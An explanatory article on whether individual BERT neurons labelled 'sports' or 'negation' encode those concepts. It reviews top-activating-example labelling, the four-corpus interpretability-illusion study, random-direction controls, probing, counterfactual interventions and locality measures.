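# Concept neurons in BERT: whether neurons labelled "sports" or "negation" encode those concepts

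## BERT, its neurons and what a concept label claims

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model, a neural network that learns patterns in text by predicting missing words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it at Google in October 2018, in *BERT*. It converts a passage of text into lists of numbers, which other programs use to sort sentences into categories or find the answer to a question. *BERT* reports that users need to add only one output layer to adapt the trained network to such a task.

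Each position in one of these lists is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. Some neurons have their highest activations on sentences that visibly share a subject or a construction. Researchers give such a neuron a label, such as "sports" or "negation", and call it a concept neuron. No single BERT neuron is established as the "sports" neuron or the "negation" neuron, but the labels are useful examples because sport is a topic and negation is a grammatical operation, so they need rather different evidence.

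### How BERT turns a sentence into numbers

BERT splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, the vector has 768 numbers (dimensions), and twelve layers revise it in turn. Every layer has an attention step, which mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector by itself. Attention uses tokens on both the left and the right, so the vector for "bat" differs between a sentence about cricket and one about caves.

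BERT's training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of novels, about 3.3 billion words. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token, swaps 10% for random words and leaves 10% unchanged, and the network has to predict the originals. Given "The goalkeeper saved the penalty" with the last word hidden, BERT should assign "penalty" a high probability. The training includes no labels for sport or negation. If a neuron responds to either concept, it does so because that response helped with prediction or was a by-product of something else that helped.

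BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another in the source text. For this task, its designers put an extra token, called CLS for "classification", at the front of every input and fed its final vector to a small classifier. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes it as the token for classifying a whole sequence. Many researchers therefore use the CLS vector to represent the whole sentence. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) uses the CLS vector from the final layer of BERT-base without further training. This is convenient, but without further training the CLS vector is a poor summary for many purposes, often worse than a plain average of word vectors. The alternative is to combine a neuron's activations over all the words of the sentence.

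### Hidden-state neurons and feed-forward neurons

The word "neuron" has several meanings in this literature. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) uses it for a single dimension of any component's output. By this definition, the output of a BERT-base layer has 768 neurons, and the output of one attention head, a subunit of the attention step, has 64.

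A hidden-state neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that a layer outputs for each token. A feed-forward neuron sits inside the feed-forward step, which computes

FFN(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here x is the token's vector. The matrix W₁ expands it to 3,072 numbers, the function g changes each one separately, and W₂ brings the result back to 768. The terms b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Each of the 3,072 outputs of g is a feed-forward neuron. In BERT, g is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

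Because g works on one number at a time, its result depends on the choice of axes. A simpler function of the same family, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives the same point the coordinates (1.41, 0). The function leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Replacing a network's feed-forward neurons with blends of them therefore changes what it computes. Each neuron has its own threshold, and there is some reason to expect training to give each a separate role, but one neuron may still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

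The argument is weaker for hidden-state neurons. Later steps mostly multiply the hidden state by matrices, and a matrix can extract a blend of coordinates as easily as a single one. If an engineer rotated the hidden state x with a matrix R and adjusted the next matrix W to undo the rotation, the product would still be W(RᵀR)x = Wx, so multiplication gives no axis a special status. However, BERT normalises the hidden state after each step and gives each of the 768 coordinates its own learned scale and offset, so the axes keep some special status. The limited evidence suggests that this effect is slight. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in the ten sentences that ranked highest on a neuron or on a randomly chosen blend of neurons. The annotators found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the blends.

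Bolukbasi and colleagues studied hidden-state neurons, whereas Dai and others, whose work Sajjad and colleagues review, looked for factual knowledge in feed-forward neurons. A result about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other.

### A neuron as one direction among many

Reading a neuron is a special case of reading a direction. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Its value on a sentence is the dot product of the weights and the activations, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the direction is called a basis vector, and the dot product is the activation of a single neuron.

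Two dimensions are enough to show this. The activations below are invented.

| Sentence | Activations | Neuron 1: weights (1, 0) | Neuron 2: weights (0, 1) | Direction: weights (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The striker scored twice. | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| The match never started. | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| Nobody answered the letter. | (−0.5, 0.9) | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

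For the second sentence, the direction gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.92. Neuron 1 ranks the sentence about the striker highest, and neuron 2 ranks the one about the unanswered letter highest. The direction ranks the one about the cancelled match highest, and this is the only sentence that combines sport with negation. All three rankings come from the same six numbers. BERT-base has 768 such axes and infinitely many directions between them.

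Sajjad and colleagues call a neuron "focused" if it learns a single concept by itself, and use "group" neurons for those that represent a concept only in combination. Labelling one neuron "sports" assumes that it is focused. If a group represents the concept instead, each member may seem only weakly related to sports, or may seem to encode something else. Whether combinations can be labelled more reliably is an empirical question.

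### Three things a label can claim

"This is a sports neuron" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The association claim is that the neuron's activation is often high when the concept is present, or at least higher than when the concept is absent. The exclusivity claim is that the activation is high on all inputs with the concept and on no others. The use claim is that BERT uses the neuron to process the concept, so changing the neuron would change the output.

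| Claim | A "sports" neuron | A "negation" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Higher on average for match reports than for recipes | Higher on average for sentences with "not" or "never" than for other sentences |
| Exclusivity | High for a chess final and for a child's first penalty kick; low for a presidential race and for a battle that ends in defeat | High for "She left without paying"; low for "Not only did she win, she broke the record", where "not" does not deny the win |
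| Use | Lowering it makes "goal" a less likely filler for a gap in a match report and leaves gaps in recipes alone | Lowering it moves BERT's output for "The door is not open" towards its output for "The door is open" |

A neuron can be strongly associated with a rare concept and still activate mostly on sentences unrelated to it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences concern sport, and a neuron activates strongly on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the other 950. That is 80% of the sports sentences and 10% of the rest, but 95 of the 135 sentences that activate it strongly (70%) have nothing to do with sport. The ten sentences with the highest activations might still all be match reports, and someone who read only those ten would not see that the neuron also responds to other subjects.

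Testing exclusivity also requires deciding what activation counts as high and what the concept includes, since the label specifies neither. It is not obvious, for example, whether "unhappy" or "refused to sign" should count as negation. A tester who decides such cases after seeing the activations can make almost any label appear to fit.

Whether a neuron responds only to one concept and whether BERT uses it for that concept are separate questions. A neuron could track sport perfectly without affecting any later step in the model. BERT may also rely on a neuron for negation while using it for other purposes. Sajjad and colleagues similarly point out that methods that correlate activations with concepts do not show how much a neuron matters to the model's performance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this gap by investigating which linguistic information BERT uses when it predicts words,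 whereas most earlier work examined only which information a researcher could extract.

BERT's architecture limits what the model can use hidden-state neurons in the final CLS vector for. No attention step comes after the twelfth layer, and BERT predicts each masked word from that word's own final vector. The final CLS vector goes only to the sentence-order classifier, so a "sports" neuron there cannot influence any word prediction, however closely its activation tracks sports. It can affect other outputs only if someone trains a new classifier on the CLS vector.

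### When information counts as representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into three testable criteria for language models: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

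Harding's test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about the property. The amount of information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before h is known and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never smaller than H(Z | h). If half of all sentences contain a negation, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about negation. Harding's test is meant for whole vectors. To test the label of a single neuron, the probe should be given only that neuron's activation.

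Testing for use requires an intervention, a change to the activations while BERT runs. The change should lower every plausible probe's confidence about the property and leave the results of probes for other properties roughly the same. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". In one of Harding's examples, BERT must fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If removing information about grammatical number makes the two verb forms about equally likely, that is evidence that BERT uses the information. A shift from present to past tense would not be evidence of this, even if it made the output worse, because tense is unrelated to grammatical number.

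The misrepresentation criterion concerns errors. Harding imagines a BERT trained to judge grammar that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would push the activations towards "noun" and see whether BERT then accepts the sentence. The criterion matters for exclusivity because, without such a test, a defender of a label can attribute every exception to an error by the model. Suppose a "negation" neuron stays low on "She left without paying". Either the label is wrong, or it is right and BERT has failed to represent the negation. If raising the neuron's activation corrects a mistake in BERT's output, that favours the second explanation.

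Not everyone accepts the whole list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition and a closely related condition on use, but drops misrepresentation as a test and argues against making representation relative to a task. *Use and usability* (2026) adds a stage between decodable and used information, because downstream processes can use a state only if it is available to them. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. In all three works, information alone does little to establish representation.

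Probes can find concept information that a network does not appear to use, as an experiment on image models shows. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) derived four tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts and applied them to five networks. The images showed simple shapes, and each of the 18 classes combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. The networks named the class correctly for about 98% of the standard images. Probes could identify the component concepts, mostly even in combinations absent from their training data. The researchers could also remove one component from the activations while leaving the others largely intact, and they tested whether this changed how the networks named the classes. After they removed layout, for instance, the networks should have had to guess it, but they still did far better than chance.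 The classifier evidently relied on a different part of the activations from the probes. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their removal method may explain the result, since it removed only one linear direction at a time, but removing more directions damaged every concept at once.

### Tests beyond the original examples

An out-of-distribution test checks a label on inputs unlike those used to create it. A "sports" label based on encyclopedia articles should still hold for novels and web forum questions. Such a test mainly challenges claims of exclusivity, and it can be hard to pass. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared four corpora, the apparent meaning of the same neuron often changed from one to the next.

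Counterfactual tests change one thing and measure the effect. In one kind, the tester writes a minimal pair, two input sentences that differ only in the concept, and compares the neuron's activation on each. "The captain spoke to his men before the match" and "The captain spoke to his men before the battle" are such a pair for sport. Negation is harder to isolate, because "The keeper did not save the shot" is also longer than "The keeper saved the shot". A control such as "The keeper did indeed save the shot" helps separate the effect of negation from that of the extra words. If the activation changes with the concept across many such pairs, sentence length and writing style become poor explanations for the neuron's behaviour, but the test does not show whether BERT uses the neuron.

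The other kind changes the network's internal state instead of the sentence, so it tests what the network uses. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) combined this method with probes on a BERT trained for inferences under negation. The task depends on how two words are related. For example, "He does not own a dog" implies "He does not own a poodle", but not the reverse. The paper used probes to suggest where BERT stored that relation and interventions to examine how BERT used it. The search covered 36 vectors of 768 neurons each, at three token positions in each of twelve layers. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) likewise changed what BERT's word vectors encoded about the boundaries of relative clauses, left the rest of each vector unchanged, and found that BERT uses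 those boundaries to choose between singular and plural verbs. To test the label of one neuron, a researcher has to change only that neuron.

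## Labels from the sentences that activate a neuron most

To label a neuron with a concept, researchers usually run a collection of sentences through BERT, sort them by that neuron's activation and read the few at the top. If those sentences have something in common, it becomes the neuron's label.

### The procedure

The researcher first picks a neuron, which means fixing a layer, a token position and a coordinate, and then a corpus S, the collection of sentences to rank. BERT turns each sentence s into a vector h(s) at the chosen position. The sentence's score on a direction v is v · h(s), which for a single neuron is just the activation. The researcher keeps

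T(v, S) = the k sentences in S with the highest v · h(s),

where k is a small number such as 10. Finally a person, or in newer work a language model, reads these sentences and describes what they share.

Suppose that of the ten sentences that activate a neuron most, nine come from football reports and one from an obituary of a tennis player. The reader labels the neuron "sports" without having looked at the rest of the corpus. The list also depends on which corpus is used. Almost any neuron could be labelled "sports" if the corpus contained only match reports, and none could be if it contained no sport.

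Researchers first used this method on image networks, whose neurons they usually call units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. The researchers planted three misfits to check that the workers were paying attention. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. For text networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mentions apparently interpretable neurons in recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and were common before architectures like BERT's replaced them.

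### One neuron on four corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT using four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from the website Quora (QQP), a benchmark of questions and Wikipedia passages (QNLI), Wikipedia itself, and a collection of books. They recorded each sentence's final CLS vector from the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capital letters. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences with the highest activations in each corpus, or about one sentence in 15,600 on average. They ranked the sentences using the raw vectors, but scaling all the vectors to the same length generally left the top sentences unchanged.

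The sentences that activated neuron 221 most had a different theme in each of three corpora. They mentioned song titles in the first, reported historical events with their dates in the second, and described characters in a story handling objects in the third. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common such patterns are, the researchers gave each set of ten sentences to two annotators. Each set came from a single neuron, a random direction, or a random draw of sentences, and the annotators did not know which.

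| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activations of one neuron | 80% |
| Highest values on a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw from the corpus | 14% |

The 14% is the rate at which two people both find a pattern in sentences selected without using the activations. The rate for neurons is far higher, so the activations group sentences by something that readers can recognise. However, the pattern often differs between corpora. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have only one.

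In the paper's sample table of patterns, "Sporting" appears only under Wikipedia. A longer list in the appendix adds Olympians, international sports and soccer, again only under Wikipedia. The Quora list has school exams, films and Indian cities instead, and the list for the books has flirtation, body parts and fantasy travel. Quora certainly contains questions about sport, but they formed no pattern at the top of any Quora ranking the annotators saw. The sample is small, so their absence proves little, but someone who called one of these neurons "sports" would be relying on Wikipedia sentences alone.

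Neither list contains negation, which may be due more to the method than to BERT. A reader can quickly see that ten sentences about football share a topic. But ten sentences that share only the word "not" could be about ten different subjects, and a reader looking for a theme might conclude that there is none. The method therefore favours topics and easily noticed formats, such as quotation marks or formulas, over grammatical operations.

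### The comparison with random directions

The 82% figure is the more damaging result for the idea of concept neurons. Random directions produce patterns in their top sentences as often as neurons do, and nobody thinks that a direction picked at random after training is dedicated to a concept. Whatever explains those patterns could also explain the patterns on neurons, which researchers usually take as a sign that a neuron is dedicated to a concept.

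With 768 dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to lie so close to a single neuron that the pattern could really belong to that neuron. If the direction has length 1, its squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√768, or 0.036. The direction therefore combines hundreds of neurons, and none of them dominates.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already made this comparison for images. They ranked images by the activation of single units and by their values on random directions, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a network for photographs. In both networks the top images visibly resembled each other, but no more for units than for random directions. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual units. Their evidence was example images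 that the reader can inspect, without counts from annotators.

Four years later another group tested the same idea with labelled data and obtained the opposite result. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes. They had images in which people had marked the regions that show each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps or grass. For each unit they took the regions with the top 0.5% of activations, M, and compared them with the marked regions for a concept, L. The score is

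IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

the area that M and L share divided by the area that they cover together. A unit counted as a detector for its best concept if the score exceeded 0.04. The researchers then rotated the axes at random and repeated the measurement. If most directions were equally meaningful, the number of different concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%, although the rotation destroyed no information. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

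Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the few images that activate a direction most have anything visible in common, and almost any direction passes that test. Bau and colleagues used a much harder test, checking whether a unit's strong activations match a specified concept across a whole dataset. The annotators who worked on BERT were given a test like Szegedy's, so neurons and random directions could still differ on a stricter test even though the annotators scored them equally.

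There is reason to doubt that BERT's hidden-state neurons would do as well as the image units, though. A nonlinear function acts separately on each of AlexNet's units, as it does on each of BERT's feed-forward neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats such activations as having special axes and the hidden state as having none. A visible pattern among a hidden-state neuron's top sentences therefore gives no reason to prefer that neuron to any other direction. The annotation study could not determine whether the neuron has some advantage that people cannot see in ten sentences.

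### How much the annotation study can support

The study used only 25 neuron sets across all four corpora. At most six neurons can have had a set from every corpus, since seven would need 28 sets. The average of 2.5 patterns probably comes from about six neurons, less than 1% of the 768. If it comes from more, some of them lacked a set from at least one corpus, which weakens the comparison between corpora. Later accounts tend to omit the number of neurons. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), for example, repeats the figure of 2.5 without it.

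The percentages are imprecise for the same reason. A rate of 80% means 20 of the 25 neuron sets. If these sets were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 61% to 91%. Neurons could be noticeably easier or harder to label than random directions without a sample of this size showing it. Across all conditions, six annotators made 204 judgements of sets, covering about a hundred different sets if two people judged each. The annotators also differed considerably in how readily they saw patterns.

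Neuron 221 shows that a label from one corpus can fail on another. One clear case is enough to support this main warning, so small numbers matter less for it. The study cannot show what share of BERT's neurons behave the same way.

It also examined only the final CLS vector, which plays no part in BERT's word predictions and may be an unusual place to look for concepts. A CLS neuron has a single activation for the whole sentence, which suits a topic such as sport better than it suits negation. In "The keeper, who had not slept, saved the penalty", for example, "not" applies to sleeping but not to the save. A better way to look for a negation neuron would be to record activations at "not" and at the two verbs, in earlier layers as well as the final one.

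The ten sentences that activate a neuron most come from one extreme of its activation range. They show nothing about sentences with moderate activations or strongly negative ones, which can also affect a model's output.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis on the vectors of individual tokens, on earlier layers of BERT and on other sentence models. No one appears to have published a full repeat of the four-corpus experiment on BERT's token vectors or on a newer encoder (a model that, like BERT, reads the words on both sides of each token). The closest evidence comes from decoders, which predict the next word from the ones before it.

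### Token-level evidence from other models

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues applied the procedure to feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer decoder. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 out of 65,536. They ranked prefixes instead of whole sentences, so "I love dogs" supplied three items: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in natural language processing then read the top 25 prefixes for each neuron and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three. Each neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. Together the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of these prefixes.

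In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were superficial, and often the prefixes ended in the same word. In layers 10 to 16, topics such as television programmes became more common. A reader could easily mistake a superficial pattern for a topic. For example, the top prefixes for one neuron in the first layer all ended in "substitutes", but one was apparently about a player coming off the bench, another about equipment in German service, and a third about artistic decisions. In a corpus of match reports, all of its top prefixes might have been about football, and it would have looked like a "sports" neuron.

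This study has larger samples than the one on BERT but weaker controls. Geva and colleagues expected that three of 25 random prefixes would rarely share a pattern, but they did not compare their results against random prefixes or random directions. Only one person annotated each neuron. All the prefixes came from Wikipedia articles in the model's training data, so the study does not test whether the patterns hold in other corpora. Still, it found several patterns per neuron, which means that one label can be too simple even for a single corpus.

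Elhage and colleagues measured how often a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis that explained a feed-forward neuron's activations. People who did not know which model a neuron came from managed this for 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers, the type of network BERT is. The researchers then replaced the nonlinear function with one in which large activations suppress small ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). The share rose to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. The new function weakens a concept that is spread over many neurons but preserves one that is on a single neuron. The rise therefore suggests that the design of the network affects how far feed-forward neurons become natural units. Elhage and colleagues caution that the new function may also make other concepts harder to detect.

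An appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to replicating the random-direction result. The researchers examined the hidden state of Pythia-70M, a small decoder, token by token. For each direction, a language model wrote a description from some of the fragments with the highest activations. A second model used the description to predict the activations on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. By this measure, the coordinates of the hidden state were no more interpretable than random directions. This agrees with the BERT result even though the model, the token positions and the judge all differ, so the equal scores for BERT are less likely to have been a quirk of the CLS vector. The result is limited because the researchers set all negative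 activations to zero and tested the descriptions on the same corpus the examples came from.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked for the hidden-state coordinate that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes make up a large share of the tokens that activate it most, so a label based on those tokens would have been "apostrophes". However, the coordinate carries other information at other levels of activation.

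*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a specific next word avoid the illusion, because they should behave consistently in any context. Its prompts come from The Pile, a large mixture of text from many sources, and the top prompts for each neuron it examined came from at least two of those sources. This is a modest safeguard, because when a researcher pools several corpora and ranks them together, the sources with the highest activations fill the list and a different pattern in another source never appears. Ranking each corpus separately, as with neuron 221, avoids this. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in certain contexts.

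Recent work has not settled whether single feed-forward neurons are the right units of analysis. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes polysemantic neurons as a fundamental obstacle, because no coherent description fits them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is more favourable to neurons and claims that the circuits behind a model's behaviour involve relatively few of them. It gives individual neurons short descriptions, such as one for tokens with specific accented characters. Neither work concerns BERT's final CLS vector, so a defence of feed-forward neurons would not justify the labels there.

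### Current practice and better samples

Labels still usually come from the sentences that activate a neuron most. In 2023, OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and used the top 20 for each neuron, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. Strongly activating texts had led to better explanations than random ones. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for such labels, were originally produced the same way. The paper also uses a variant that draws 15 examples at random from the top 1,000 to cover more of the activation range. It notes earlier evidence that using more than five or ten top examples helps little. However, adding examples from the same corpus cannot show that a label fails on a different corpus.

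Contrasting examples can make a label more precise. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses them alongside the top-activating images to label neurons in image models. The top images for one neuron mostly showed Asian men in business clothes, and the contrasting images indicated that the neuron responded more to the men's apparent origin than to their clothes. For a supposed "sports" neuron in BERT, a researcher could compare the match reports that activate it most with similar sentences that activate it weakly. If reports of battles and elections also activated it strongly, but training schedules activated it weakly, "contests" would be a better label than "sports".

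Testing the label on a second corpus is a more demanding check. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a 2020 study of image networks, labelled one unit "airplane" from scene photographs. It then measured the unit's activations on aeroplanes and other objects in ImageNet, which shares no images or categories with the network's training data. The equivalent for BERT would be to label a neuron "sports" from Wikipedia sentences, then compare its activations on Quora questions about sport with those on other questions.

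*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies a test of this kind to Gemma 3 27B, a much newer model, using directions learned by a second network instead of neurons. It pairs each original text, across several languages and scripts, with a paraphrase and with an unrelated text of similar length in the same language and script. A direction that tracks sport should be active on a match report and its paraphrase, but mostly inactive on the unrelated text. The study counts every activation above a fixed threshold instead of only the highest. The median active direction reaches 1.67 times its threshold, so the comparison includes many ordinary activations that a list of the top ten would leave out.

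## Why the same neuron looks different on each corpus

Neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace such differences to three causes: the corpora occupy different parts of BERT's vector space, sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. All three can occur even if the neuron doesn't represent a concept. However, they also found words whose frequency rises or falls with a neuron's activation in all four corpora, so some of the information in a neuron is consistent across corpora.

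### Separate regions for separate corpora

A sentence's final CLS vector is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. If Quora questions fill one part of that space and sentences from novels fill another, a neuron's highest activations in each corpus come from different parts of the space, and the sentences there need not share a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues mapped the vectors in two dimensions, and the four corpora formed separate clusters. They also trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its vector, and it easily separated most of them.

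A linear classifier's success shows that the corpora differ along some directions, but not necessarily along every neuron. The researchers therefore also checked, for each neuron and each pair of corpora, whether the ranges from the tenth-highest to the highest activation overlapped. They did in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten sentences from one corpus all activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other.

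Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had already found similar regions with different texts. They took 2,000 sentences each from film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged BERT-base's final vectors over the tokens of each sentence, and an algorithm sorted the averages into five clusters without source labels. When they named each cluster after its most common source, the name was right for 87.7% of the sentences. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 53.7%. Since the experiment used token averages, the separation is not limited to the CLS vector.

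The errors suggest that the regions follow subject and style, and match the sources only because the sources differ in both. The subtitle "Oxygen supply at 50%." ended up among the medical documents, and more than half of the 597 sentences wrongly placed in the software cluster contained numbers. A Wikipedia sentence about a cup final and a Quora question about the offside rule share a subject but not a style, so BERT may place them far apart. A neuron's top Wikipedia sentences could then be about sport while none of its top Quora sentences are.

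The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes the illusion to dataset bias. Dataset bias explains why the themes differ between corpora, but not why a neuron's top sentences share a theme at all.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

BERT places similar sentences near each other. The sentences with the highest values on a direction may therefore all come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of the corpus, and would look coherent even if the direction has no meaning. This would also explain why random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

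Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as sport:

- A local concept forms only a cluster. Sentences about sport lie together, but in no direction do they become steadily more common.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction, but only within the region that one corpus fills.
- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about sport become more common from any starting point.

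BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space, and a neuron's activation increases along one direction in that space. Wikipedia and Quora sentences occupy different regions. If sport is a local concept, sentences about it form a cluster somewhere in the space. If it is a dataset-level concept, they become denser as activation increases in the Wikipedia region but not in the Quora region. If it is global, they become denser as activation increases in both regions.

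The table shows the same pattern with invented numbers. It divides each corpus into fifths by activation, from lowest to highest, and gives the share of sentences about sport in each fifth.

| Type of concept | Wikipedia | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 4%, 3%, 5%, 3%, 4% | 2%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Dataset-level | 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% | 2%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Global | 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% | 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% |

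In any of these rows, the ten highest-activating Wikipedia sentences could all come from football reports without visibly changing the percentages, because the top fifth of that corpus contains about 40,700 sentences. The top ten can therefore share a theme even when the percentages show no trend.

A reader can also miss a real global direction by looking only at its top ten sentences. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top sentences for a "sports" direction might also share a date format, which a reader could notice first. In the second corpus, one of neuron 221's top sentences was about a new stadium for the football club Everton, but the visible pattern was historical events with dates. Bolukbasi and colleagues also describe a direction that combines ten global concepts. Its top ten sentences might each illustrate a different concept, so a reader would find no pattern.

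### The locality score

To test whether visible patterns come from local clusters, the researchers took the ten top sentences on a direction and found the ten sentences closest to each in the full space, measuring closeness by the dot product of their vectors. They then compared the dot products between the top sentences and their neighbours with those between the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences are as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours, they probably all come from the same neighbourhood.

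The locality score measures how far the histograms of these two sets, h₁ and h₂, overlap:

L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)),

where i runs over the bins. Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no occupied bin in common score 0. For example, if three bins contain shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in one histogram and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the other, the smaller values add up to 0.6 and the larger ones to 1.4, so L is about 0.43.

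The table gives the average scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Corpus | Meaningful to annotators | Meaningless to annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| Quora (QQP) | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Questions and Wikipedia passages (QNLI) | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
| Wikipedia | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
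| Books | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The difference has the predicted sign in every corpus, although in QNLI and Wikipedia the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. All the scores are very low. If the shares in each histogram add up to 1, a score of 0.026 means the two histograms have about 5% of their content in common, compared with 2% for a score of 0.010. Narrow bins and small samples would lower the score even for similar sets, so its absolute size is hard to interpret. The result supports the view that local clusters contribute to the patterns, but it only weakly supports the researchers' stronger conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry.

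The contents of the "meaningless" group are also unclear. Both annotators found a pattern in every Wikipedia set that came from a neuron or a random direction, so none of these sets could serve as a meaningless example. The Wikipedia score of 0.016 may come from random draws of sentences, or from individual sentences that did not fit a pattern. If it comes from random draws, the comparison partly reflects the fact that a direction selected only one of the groups.

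Even a high score would not show that a concept is merely local, because the sentences at the far end of a global direction can also be similar to one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a direction does not encode a global concept if its meaning changes between corpora. For neurons like 221, this argument is stronger evidence against a global concept than the score is, but it assumes that a direction can encode only one global concept.

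### Disagreement between annotators

The six annotators differed greatly in how many patterns they recorded. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, or about 0.6 per set, while another found 40 in 25 sets, or 1.6 per set. Some of these patterns may reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

The controls limit how much imagined patterns can explain. The two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern for 38% of the random draws, but for only 8% of the sets from neurons and 18% of those from random directions. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and about 5 for random draws. If the patterns were mostly imaginary, they should have been almost as strong in random draws.

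Annotator error could affect the average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron more. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, which may have influenced their descriptions. The researchers decided by hand which descriptions meant the same thing. For example, their list for QNLI includes both "military conflict" and "war history". If a neuron had both, counting them as one pattern or two would change the average.

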